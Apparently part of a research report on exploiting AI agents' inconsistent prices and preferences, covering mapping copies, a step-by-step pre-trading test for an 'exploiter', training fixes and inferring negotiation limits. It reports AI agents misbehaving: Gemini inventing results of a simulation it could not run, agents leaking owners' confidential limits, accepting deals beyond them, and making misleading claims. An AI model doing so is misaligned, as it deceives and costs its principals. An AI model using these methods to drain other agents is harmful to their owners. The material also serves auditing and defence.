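Some reported sensitivity to wording is an artefact of how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same test questions in 12 phrasings. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities it gave to the listed options, its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across phrasings, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether Gemma 2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

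These questions have correct answers, which a model can express in many ways. Prices leave less room for this kind of error, since 0.38 and 0.41 differ however the exploiter reads them. But an exploiter who infers choices from log-probabilities, or records every refusal as a "no", could make the same mistake. Buecheler and colleagues excluded one model because 21% of its replies gave no usable choice.

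Some sensitivity to phrasing remains even with better scoring. When people graded a sample of the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, the phrasing changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how rephrasing changed the influence of words and combinations of words on a model's output. Across 50 open-weight models, sensitivity was lower in larger models, in fine-tuned models, and when the prompt included worked examples. A live agent whose system prompt contains such examples may therefore be less sensitive to phrasing than the bare model.

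### One conversation or several

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal tested whether a model's probabilities are more consistent when it can see its earlier answers. They wrote 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules. Paleka and colleagues had also tested two of these rules, the ones about opposites and rewordings. The third rule is that a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one.

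They put the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, first in separate conversations and then all in one. The table lists three of Gemini's contradictions from the separate conversations. The last column shows the smallest profit an exploiter could make by trading one $1 ticket on each question at these prices.

| First question | Second question | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
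| China blockades Taiwan by a given date: 35% | China does not: 88% | 23 cents |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 60% | At least 75%: 80% | 20 cents |
| At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | 7 cents |

Across separate conversations, an exploiter could make a Dutch book in over half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts showed the same pattern.

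The figure for separate conversations overstates how often an exploiter could profit. The researchers counted any deviation, however small, and sampled answers with some randomness, so chance alone could produce a violation. Some pairs also weren't exact opposites. For example, one pair asked whether Elon Musk would "be removed" as head of Tesla before 2027 and whether he would still hold the job on January 1. Both answers would be no if he resigned.

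The drop within one conversation is still a serious problem for an exploiter. A map made in separate sessions may show a profitable Dutch book that disappears when the live agent prices all the tickets in one session. An agent that opens a new session for each request may be as inconsistent as the copies, but one that first reads a record of its earlier quotes can make the next one consistent with them.

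An agent that is consistent within each conversation can still contradict itself between conversations. Suppose it prices a blockade first, at 0.35, and then no blockade at 0.65. In another conversation, it prices no blockade first, at 0.88, and then a blockade at 0.12. An exploiter could buy the blockade ticket for 0.12 in the second conversation and sell it for 0.35 in the first. To find such differences, the exploiter should map whole conversations with the questions in different orders, as well as single questions.

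### Tools, randomness and suspicion

Filbry and colleagues also showed how much a tool can change the probability a model gives. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a puzzle about identifying an invented protein, which was too complicated to solve exactly by hand. The correct probability for one protein was about 26%. Without a way to run code, Gemini described a simulation it couldn't run, made up the results, and answered 85%. When it could run Python, it answered 27%. An exploiter who mapped a copy without the tool might expect a live agent that has it to pay 85 cents for a ticket it values at 27 cents.

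Randomness can make a trade lose money even if nothing else differs between the copy and the live agent. Suppose a copy's average prices for two tickets allow a profit of 0.05, but each live quote varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, as in Yamin and colleagues' medical data. If the variations are independent and follow a bell curve, the trade will be profitable 64% of the time.

It is less clear how much a model's prices change when it suspects a test, because none of these studies compared copies that suspected a test with copies that didn't. A copy might accept a losing bet that the live agent would refuse, because the copy's money is obviously imaginary. Real offers can look suspicious too. When one product in Allouah and colleagues' shop was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, some models dismissed the difference as a display error or an outdated listing. An exploiter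 can partly check the effect of suspicion by making the same offer with and without obvious signs of a test, such as play money.

### When the live prices differ

Small changes in price can turn a guaranteed profit into a guaranteed loss. In the earlier example of three overlapping stock bets, now with rounded prices and one full ticket on each, the exploiter plans to buy the first two tickets for 0.78 together and sell the third for 0.82, making 0.04 whatever happens.

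| Ticket | Planned trade | Copy's price | Live price |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | Buy | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| From 0 to 1 | Buy | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| From −1 to 1 | Sell | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Guaranteed result | | Gain of 0.04 | Loss of 0.01 |

No price moved by more than 0.02, but all three moved against the exploiter, for a total of 0.05. The live prices are still incoherent, but in the opposite direction. An exploiter who saw them in time could sell the first two tickets for 0.81 together, buy the third for 0.80, and make 0.01.

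As with the swaps in a money pump, every extra bet makes a book more likely to fail. If each of three bets has an 80% chance of being available at the planned price, and the chances are independent, all three will be available only 51% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each bet would need to be available about 96.5% of the time. The chances may not be independent, since a single change to the system prompt could affect all three prices. If each bet still has an 80% chance, the chance of completing the book could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the failures overlap.

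The danger is greatest if the exploiter discovers the change after it has started trading. Suppose it has bought the first two tickets for a total of 0.78 when the agent lowers the price it will pay for the third to 0.75. If the exploiter sells at that price, it is certain to lose 0.03. If it doesn't sell, it holds a gamble that pays 1 only if the return lands between −1 and 1. If the true chance of that is 68%, the gamble is worth 0.68, which is 0.10 less than the exploiter paid.

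An exploiter who sees all three prices before trading can avoid this, provided the agent has to honour them. The exploiter can recalculate the book, reverse it if necessary, or decline to trade at no cost. With a 51% chance of making 0.04, the exploiter would average about 0.02 per attempt. Trading one ticket at a time would wipe out that profit, because the other 49% of attempts would lose an average of 0.042.

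But asking for all three prices in one conversation may also lead the agent to make them consistent. Asking in separate sessions avoids this only if the agent's software still honours quotes that are no longer in the model's context.

### When the exploiter chooses the wording

When an agent's prices depend on how a question is worded, a map of them is less reliable, but the agent also violates the law of one price. An exploiter who chooses the wording can profit directly from the difference, as in the example of Jev's two prices for the same question.

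The exploiter relies on the difference between two prices and doesn't need to predict either one exactly. Suppose copies price a ticket at 0.55 under one description and 0.50 under another. If the live agent's system prompt lowers both prices by 0.10, the difference is still 0.05. But a system prompt can also shrink the difference, as the instruction about a price-sensitive user shrank the premiums for position.

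Copies make it easy to search for effective wordings, such as the irrelevant remarks that made stock forecasts less consistent. Allouah and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 what a shopping agent had bought, then asked it to rewrite product titles without inventing features. Three quarters of the new titles had no clear effect, but some had a large one. One new title for a mousepad raised its market share by 21.8 percentage points when the shopping agent ran on GPT-4.1. The same title gained only 5.3 points with Claude, and its gain of 2.0 points with Gemini could have been chance, so an exploiter would do better to search for wordings on the live agent's own model.

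This approach fails if the exploiter can't control what the agent reads. A betting exchange may use fixed descriptions, or the agent's software may convert every offer into a standard form before the model sees it. In that case, the exploiter has to map the agent's responses to the standard form and can't profit from differences between the exploiter's own wordings.

An auditor should count a change in behaviour as a breach of the law of one price only if the two versions describe the same trade for the same owner under the same instructions. An agent that pays less after its owner tells it to save money is following a new instruction, so the lower price is not a breach.

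### A test before trading

An exploiter can use the following procedure to test a planned Dutch book or money pump on copies. An auditor can use it to assess someone else's claim, ideally with the live agent's system prompt and tools.

1. **Match the live agent.** Use the same model version, reasoning setting, tools and offer format. If the system prompt is unknown, write several plausible ones, including one that tells the agent to save money, and test the trades under each.

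2. **Fix the plan.** Write down the trades, their order, the prices and the expected profit before running any further tests. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a failure by changing the plan.

3. **Reword the offers.** Write at least four new versions with the same meaning and keep all the results, including the bad ones. If the exploiter controls the wording, the trade only has to work with the chosen version. If someone else controls it, the trade should work with nearly all of them.

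4. **Reorder the options and questions.** Put each option first equally often, as Buecheler and colleagues did, but report the results for each order separately. Run the trades both in one conversation and in separate ones.

5. **Use held-out cases.** Test the plan on wordings and products that played no part in the search. Suppose 20 wordings all earn nothing, and chance shifts each measurement by about 1 cent. The best of the 20 will still appear to earn about 1.9 cents. Buecheler and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the strongest of nine sales claims and then measuring it again on new data. It was still worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average claim.

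6. **Count completed trades.** For each run, record whether the copy accepted every trade and how much money it lost. An average price can look profitable even if no single run would make money. If 29 independent runs all succeed, the exploiter can be 95% confident that the true success rate under the tested conditions is at least 90%.

7. **Check again on the day.** Repeat a few questions whose usual answers are known, to see whether the model has changed. Then ask the live agent for firm quotes, or start with a stake small enough to lose.

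## Whether training will remove the inconsistencies

Mapping a model's inconsistencies is useful only while it has some, and developers have their own reasons to want consistent models. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that developers can't make them consistent, because predicting the next word differs in structure from estimating a probability or choosing the best option.

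### Goldstein's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A language model gives each possible next word a probability.
2. It outputs either the most probable word or a random draw from those probabilities.
3. In an ideally rational model, the word probabilities fit the meanings of the sentences. For example, "yes" must be as probable after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?"
4. The model is unsure which statement about probabilities or preferences should come next.

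Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model's word probabilities are divided among three opinions about them.

| Opinion | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each opinion is coherent. But a model that always outputs the most probable answer will give 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for "A or B", because two opinions with a combined weight of 0.6 both put "A or B" at 30%. If tickets pay $100, an exploiter can sell the agent the A ticket for $30 and the B ticket for $40, buy the "A or B" ticket for $30, and keep $40 whatever happens.

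A person with the same doubts would average the opinions by weight and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent. The model picks one opinion per question, and can pick a different one for the next question. Preferences can become inconsistent in the same way. If a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6.

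Goldstein's result is less general than the paper's title suggests. For a model that always gives its most probable answer, the result requires the leading opinion to have a weight below 0.5, and the other opinions to agree with each other about some events and disagree about others. A model could also avoid inconsistency by averaging the opinions internally and then assigning all its probability to the resulting answer. Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme predictions, and that human writing about probabilities is too varied for a model that imitates it accurately to assign all its probability to one continuation.

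That reply is much weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning, which Goldstein sets aside as irrelevant. Such training rewards good answers instead of accurate imitation. A reward for accurate forecasts favours the averaged answer, 21%, and a model can earn it by writing 21% every time. Andrews reports that when Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on forecasting outcomes, it also broke fewer of Paleka and colleagues' consistency rules, although the training didn't target them.

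A model that reasons can also do the averaging in writing. Once its reasoning ends with "so about 21%", the next words are easy to predict. The uncertainty is then in the reasoning, which may go differently in the next session.

Andrews and Sarkar's results allow a rough test. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, was the most coherent of their 15 models, but its odds still allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. A small amount of incoherence therefore remained in this model despite reinforcement learning and reasoning. Its cause may not be the one Goldstein describes, because a model that works out each answer separately can give slightly inconsistent figures even if it is sure of each one.

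*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) gives an earlier proof about the probabilities of sentences. A model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings it could write, so a sentence and its negation together get less than 1 if any other string gets a share. This matters less when an exploiter asks the model to state a probability as a number, because the model can write "100%" after any number of logical truths. Asher and Bhar propose treating "not" as an instruction to subtract a probability from 1, rather than as another word to process.

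### Two authors, two prices

Dragonevskiy finds a different cause in how models learn from text. Suppose two authors each wrote half of a body of text. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. The first wrote 70% of the formal passages and 30% of the casual ones, and the second wrote the rest.

A model that imitates this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. An exploiter can buy a ticket on the claim for 0.3 by asking casually, sell one for 0.7 by asking formally, and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the styles are split (1 + ρ)/2 to (1 − ρ)/2 between the authors, the two prices differ by ρ, so buying one ticket and selling another earns ρ, or ρ/2 per unit staked.

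The odds the model gives in each style are correct as a prediction of how text in that style would continue. Training scores the model on one passage at a time and never compares its answers to the same question in two styles, so more text or a larger model would only make it imitate each style more closely. To remove the inconsistency, a developer has to add that comparison to the training.

One objection is that the model is being reasonable, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this for the original text. But someone questioning a live agent can choose any style, so the choice is not evidence of whether the claim is true. An exploiter would choose whichever style gave the better price.

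The theorem applies to a perfect imitator, and later training could shrink the gap in a real model. The gap also depends on disagreement among the authors being imitated. Dragonevskiy's measurements of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, fit that pattern. The model answered in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Books using negations and paraphrases earned almost nothing on capital cities or on which of two people was older, but a median of 0.43 per unit staked on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. However, Dragonevskiy found this pattern only after looking at the data, and a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model from the same family barely showed it.

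### What a limited bookie can find

A developer who wanted to remove every inconsistency couldn't count on finding them all. Checking a long list of prices for full coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1 to each of several hundred claims like "A or B or not C". These prices are coherent only if some combination of true and false values makes all the claims true, and finding one is a classic hard problem in computer science.

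A bookie who uses at most three tickets at a time avoids this difficulty. A hundred claims form 166,650 pairs and triples, and checking each one takes a linear program with at most eight atoms. Allowing a fourth ticket adds about 3.9 million groups, which is still manageable. The hardest books to find tend to need many tickets, which makes them the least attractive to an exploiter.

Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to a point. An exception is an agent certain of a single complete story about the world. It can quickly assign any claim a probability of 0 or 1 by checking it against the story, and these probabilities are perfectly coherent no matter how wrong the story is. Training that rewards only coherence could therefore produce a confident and useless model.

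### Training against a simulated bookie

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer factual questions. In four of the eight runs, the training also penalised the model by the profit a simulated bookie could make from its answers. The bookie could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats.

The penalty worked on negations, where the median profit was 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 in the runs without a bookie. But half of the penalised runs collapsed. Some answers moved to 0.5, which is coherent because the probabilities of a claim and its negation then add up to 1. Others became extreme and were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. In two runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons.

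In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy weakened the penalty and added an anchor, which penalized squared error on claims known to be true or false. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts, anchor and bookie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

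Eight of the ten runs with the bookie avoided collapse. Runs with the anchor but no bookie had a mean profit of 0.137 across formats, so the improvement there came from the bookie. Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more consistent, so developers can't assume that improving accuracy will also improve consistency.

The remaining 0.041 would still interest an exploiter, since it is about 20 times the average profit on GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. It also comes from formats the model was trained on, and new wordings can bring back a little more incoherence. Phi-3.5, a model from another family, became almost perfectly coherent on negations that used the wording from its training. With a new phrase for "not", the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 in runs without the bookie.

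The simulated bookie doesn't need a list of valid bets. In another experiment, a small neural network divided its stake among four genuine books and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit, using only the prices and surface features such as shared words. By the end of training, it put 75% of its stake on the genuine books, up from about 50%. The model trained against it became about as coherent as models trained against the exact bookie. An exploiter could train the same kind of network to suggest which questions to ask a copy.

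The method was less stable at 7 billion parameters. With the original settings, one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. None of the four runs in a small follow-up with adjusted settings collapsed.

Dragonevskiy also found that some of Qwen2.5-7B's apparent coherence before this training was just overconfidence. The model had looked almost perfectly coherent within each format, but nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1. A model that assigns 0.99 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation offers no Dutch book on that pair, even if the claim is false. SmolLM3, a model from another developer, was more confident about real things than invented ones, so the overconfidence may be a fault of the Qwen family.

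Overconfidence also makes an agent exploitable. If the agent will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a 70% chance happens, an exploiter who sells it that ticket makes 29 cents on average. But the profit isn't guaranteed, and the exploiter has to know more about the event than the agent does.

### Other ways to repair a model

Developers often try to calibrate a model's confidence so that events it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found that common ways of estimating a model's confidence can look well calibrated and still be systematically incoherent.

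A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be exploited, as Andrews and Sarkar's 14 stock events show. Exactly seven of the 14 come true whatever the stock does, so a model that answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated over the set. But it prices each of the four separate ranges at 0.5, and only one can happen. An exploiter who sells the model a quarter of a unit of each collects 0.5 and pays out 0.25, for a profit of 0.25, which is larger than the average for any of the 15 models in the study.

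Andrews proposes training directly on coherence, using the linear program's result as the penalty. This training doesn't require knowing how events turned out, so a developer can generate as many problems as it likes, describe each in several ways, and have a second model look for the ones the first model answers inconsistently. Andrews also describes related work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who proposed extra rewards for consistent forecasts, and by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained models to copy the predictions of a program that applies Bayes' rule. The improvement in Qiu and colleagues' models carried over to new tasks.

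In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) respond to Goldstein by correcting the model's outputs without retraining it. A "rationality layer" combines the model's varying answers like the votes of a committee. For probabilities, the layer samples the model and derives coherent figures from the results. In the example with three opinions, averaging enough random answers would give the coherent 21%, 25% and 46%. If a model gives the same incoherent answers every time, averaging alone can't help, and the owner would also have to adjust the prices of related bets to fit each other.

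For preferences, the layer uses a voting rule that repeatedly splits the options into two groups in the best way. In the earlier example of four apartments, a copy preferred A to B and C, C to B and D, B to D, and D to A. Putting A and C above B and D agrees with three of the four choices between the groups, more than any other split. Splitting each group again gives the ranking A, C, B, D, which contradicts only the choice of D over A. In a simple cycle of three options, every split does equally well, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

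An exploiter who queries the bare model won't see a layer like this. The copies may accept every trade in a money pump that the live agent will refuse.

### When the owner draws the map first

The agent's owner can ask a copy anything an exploiter can, and can also include the real system prompt and tools. The owner has a reason to fix incoherent prices even if no exploiter appears. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that moving such prices to the nearest coherent ones reduces their total squared error whatever happens. For example, changing prices of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

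An owner can protect an agent from exploitation without proving that it has no preference cycles, which would take far more queries than finding one. For a fixed list of 100 apartments, a merge sort produces a ranking in at most 573 comparisons. That would cost about $30 on Claude Fable 5.2 at the earlier rate, compared with about $50 for the exploiter's search, pricing and confirmation. If the agent's software then gives each apartment a single value consistent with the ranking and refuses any swap that costs more than the difference in value, nobody can make the agent lose money through a cycle of swaps, even if the model's own preferences contain many cycles.

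The same approach works for bets if the owner knows in advance how the bets are related. The software can check each new quote against the agent's open bets and adjust it before anyone trades. Most owners of agents that run on closed models can't retrain the model freely, but they can add a check like this.

The exploiter has the advantage when options keep changing and other people write the descriptions. The software may treat "the death toll reaches four figures" and "at least 1,000 deaths" as different bets. The owner would have to anticipate every such wording, because the exploiter needs only one that works. If the exploiter has a trial account that includes the repair, it can also wait until the repair is finished and then test it, as the attackers did with KataGo's defences.

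Easy querying therefore helps the exploiter most against owners who never run the queries themselves. Goldstein suggests that people might want the inconsistencies to remain so that, if AI systems with large resources turned against humanity, people could drain those resources by repeatedly offering the systems losing trades. But a system capable of running a large part of the economy could presumably also map its own preferences and check its trades.

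## Knowing an agent's valuations compared with finding it incoherent

An agent with no inconsistencies may still overpay if a seller knows its valuations. Suppose an owner tells an agent to pay at most $100 for a used camera, and the seller would accept $60. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, so they have a gain of $40 to divide. A seller who knows the limit can ask for $100, refuse to go lower, and take the whole $40 without needing a preference cycle or Dutch book.

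The buyer is also no worse off than it would have been without the trade. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, use the standard term "individual rationality" for this safeguard, which means that a buyer never pays more than its reservation price and a seller never accepts less. A buyer who pays exactly $100 loses only compared with getting a better price. At $80, for example, it would have kept $20.

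Now suppose the agent owns camera A and has a preference cycle. It will pay $2 to swap A for C, $3 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. After one round it has the same camera and $6 less. Nothing in its preferences prevents a second round, so it can keep losing money until it runs out or somebody notices.

A coherent agent can also lose because it is wrong about the world. Suppose a working camera is worth $200 to the owner and a broken one is worth nothing. The agent thinks half of these cameras work, so it will pay up to $100. The seller knows that only 35% do, which makes the camera worth $70 on average. If the agent pays $100, it loses $30 on average, although 35% of the time the camera works and the agent comes out $100 ahead.

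| | What the exploiter has to know | Exploiter's profit | Buyer's loss compared with not trading | Bound on that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | The $100 limit | $40 | None | Zero |
| Preference cycle | The three preferences and fees | $6 a round | $6 a round | The agent's money |
| Mistaken belief | How many cameras work | $40 | $30 on average | The agent's estimate of the value minus the true average value, for each purchase |

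The zero in the first row holds only if the agent keeps to its limit, but Bergemann and colleagues report that leading language models sometimes accept deals that are worse than no deal. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept such deals in 8.9% of the price negotiations in which it knew only its own valuation. An owner can prevent this with software that blocks any payment above the limit.

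### Coherent agents with mistaken beliefs

Catonini and Lanzani (2026), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove that coherence can protect a learning agent even if it is wrong about how likely each piece of evidence was. A bookie can't guarantee a profit against an agent that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of evidence, unless the agent still thinks something possible after the evidence has ruled it out.

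But a bookie can make a mistaken agent lose on average. Catonini and Lanzani illustrate this with a variation on the Monty Hall game. In a simple version, a prize is behind one of three doors, and the agent is given a door at random. A host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors to show that it is empty. The agent wrongly thinks the prize is now equally likely to be behind either closed door, so it pays 49 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the prize is behind its own door. The true chance is still one in three, so the agent loses about 16 cents on average.

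The bookie needs to understand how the host chooses a door, but it doesn't need to know where the prize is. Catonini and Lanzani show that even an imperfect understanding can suffice if the agent's is bad enough. One agent might win its bet, but a bookie that trades with many agents that share the mistake will probably make money overall. Live agents that run on the same model are likely to share mistakes.

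A copy is useful for finding such mistakes because the exploiter can ask it for hundreds of probabilities and compare them with records or with a better forecast. The linear program won't find these mistakes, so an auditor who has ruled out a Dutch book hasn't ruled out losses from them. The auditor also hasn't ruled out the losses a coherent agent can suffer when its opponent can predict its choices.

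Mistaken beliefs can also make a coherent agent look incoherent. *Revealed Preference with Optimal Transport* (2024) models a consumer with stable preferences who misreads prices, and links those errors to a measure of how inefficient the purchases appear. An agent that confuses a price per kilogram with a price per pack might fail a coherence test of its purchases for this reason. In that case, correcting the price display would help more than retraining the agent's preferences.

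### Estimating a limit from a copy's habits

The $100 limit is in the owner's private instructions, so an exploiter won't find it by mapping the bare model. But the exploiter can use a copy to learn how the model tends to bargain under a given limit, including how low it opens, how quickly it concedes, and whether it will disclose the limit if asked.

These habits seem fairly stable. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate 1,800 times each against simulated counterparties ranging from candid to hostile. They sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening aggressively and then holding firm, and no model changed style when the counterparty changed. The differences between models were much larger than those within one model.

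Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterparties usually concede a share of the gap between their last offer and their limit, with some random variation. A rule like this makes it easy to work backwards. In an example from Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, an agent with a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second concession, $100, is 0.4 times the first. If every later concession shrinks at the same rate, the offers will approach

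2,600 + 250/(1 − 0.4) ≈ $3,017.

This estimate is sensitive to noise. If the third offer were $2,980, the same calculation would give $3,121. If the exploiter already knows from copies that the model concedes 60% of the remaining gap each time, it can estimate the limit from the last two offers as 2,850 + 130/0.6, or $3,067, which is closer to the true limit.

Real models may not follow a formula, but an exploiter can simulate them instead. It runs copies with different possible limits in their system prompts, repeats to them the offers it has made to the live agent, and counts how often they respond as the live agent did. Suppose the camera seller thinks, before the bargaining starts, that limits of $80, $100 and $150 are equally likely. The figures in the table are invented.

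| Possible limit | Copies that bargained like the live agent | Probability of this limit | Average profit from asking this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 4% | 10% | $20 |
| $100 | 30% | 75% | $36 |
| $150 | 6% | 15% | $13.50 |

The third column shows each percentage in the second column as a share of their total, 40%. In the last column, the seller is assumed to make one final offer, which the agent accepts if the price is within its limit. Without the simulation, the seller would have asked for $150 and probably lost the sale.

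Simulating ten possible limits, with 50 runs of each and six offers per run, would take 3,000 queries, or about $156 on Claude Fable 5.2 at the earlier cost per query. That is too much to spend on one camera, but the exploiter could reuse the simulated negotiations against other agents on the same model. The method fails if the live agent's instructions also change how it bargains, for example by telling it to open at half the asking price.

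### Inference from offers, and randomised offers as a defence

Rani tested how well an observer could infer the limits of a simpler agent that raised its offers by a fixed formula. The limits ranged from $2,000 to $8,000. Three machine-learning systems, trained on some of 3,000 simulated negotiations, estimated the limit to within 5% of that range, or about $300, in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time. The task was easier than it would be with a language model because, under the formula, the agent's last possible offer was always its limit.

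As a defence, Rani added random noise to the offers, with the most noise in the early rounds. The three systems' success rates fell to between 33% and 40%. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that succeeded from 97% to 90%, and reaching a deal took about 43% longer.

Another reported benefit is doubtful. Rani counts the rise in the average agreed price from 89.0% to 90.8% of the limit as an improvement, but a buyer with a $3,000 budget would pay about $54 more.

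The defence also has gaps that Rani acknowledges. Whenever the noise pushed an offer above the limit, the software reduced it to exactly the limit, so a seller who sees offers stop at one figure could guess that it is the limit. Rani's proof of privacy assumes a public ceiling instead, which the experiments didn't use. Someone who negotiates with the same agent repeatedly can combine what each negotiation reveals. The observers in the test were also passive, while a real seller can choose its offers to probe the agent. One observer did adapt to the noise, but it performed only slightly better than the comparable one that didn't (34.1% against 32.5%).

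### Limits disclosed in conversation

An agent can also reveal what it will pay through its questions and comments. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 shop for headphones in 720 conversations with a seller. In half of them, the buyer's instructions contained a confidential budget, which was one of six amounts between $50 and $500. In the other half, the instructions only described the customer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, and were written to suggest one of those amounts without stating it. Another copy of the model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

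| Buyer's instructions | Rise in the estimate for each extra $100 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential budget | $21 | $92 |
| Description of the customer | $100 | $48 |

Describing the customer revealed much more than a secret number did. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations hardly helped, since the estimate still rose by $93 for each extra $100. The buyer's questions were enough to support the estimate. For example, the agent shopping for the student asked whether better noise cancellation was worth another $40.

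However, the researchers chose the amount each description was meant to suggest, and no real customer confirmed it. The same model played the buyer, the seller and the reader, so the reader may have been unusually good at interpreting the buyer. An exploiter with a copy of the live agent's model would have the same advantage.

Some agents simply state their limit. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models that acted for people in disputes over refunds, bills, deposits and sales. Each model faced 1,435 of the benchmark's 1,764 scenarios. If the agent disclosed its limit, the other side was scripted to offer exactly that amount and refuse to improve it. A simple rule-based agent kept 70% of the available gain, but kept none of it when Liu added one sentence stating its limit.

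The models disclosed their limits in 2% (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) to 80% (Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B) of negotiations. Sixteen of the 17 models disclosed the limit more often than they broke it. An agent seeking a credit from an internet provider asked for $165 but added that it would escalate if it couldn't get at least $145, and it got $145.

Liu's script is deliberately harsher than today's AI counterparties, so these losses are close to a worst case. The disclosure rates are more useful to an auditor, who can put an invented limit into a copy's instructions and see which questions make the copy reveal it. An exploiter can run the same test before talking to the live agent.

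The models ran with their reasoning off or at low effort, and the study included none of the leading closed models. Liu also tested one model with software that checked the agent's binding steps. This prevented nearly all unauthorised deals but didn't stop disclosures, because the software didn't check the messages. An owner could also keep the real limit out of the model's instructions. In Erdogan and colleagues' example, a user hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. If the agent's instructions mention only the $500 and require it to ask before exceeding that amount, it can't disclose the $1,000.

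### What AI negotiators do with a known limit

AI sellers often do worse when they know the buyer's limit, although knowing it should help them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. The buyer and seller named prices at the same time, for up to six rounds, and traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Each model played 320 games, 80 in each of four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did.

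| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even. In the camera example, the informed sellers would earn about $11 to $17 of the $40. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed side moved towards it. Informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but the claims didn't get them a better price.

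Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar failure in car sales with ten terms to settle, including price, colour and warranty. They mainly used Qwen3-235B and ran 100 negotiations per condition. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and their reasoning showed they understood it. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for the ideal deal. Sellers used the list to please the buyer and asked for little in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

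Requiring agents to write down a concession and a demand before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

In other settings, knowing the other side's limits does help. Erdogan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 in a game in which one side made a single offer and the other could only accept or refuse. Sellers who made the offer got an average of 69% of the gain in completed deals when each side knew only that a profitable deal existed, and 97% when both knew the exact limits. When the game allowed six messages, sellers who moved first and knew the limits got 75%. Grok 4.7 still got 99% in the longer game.

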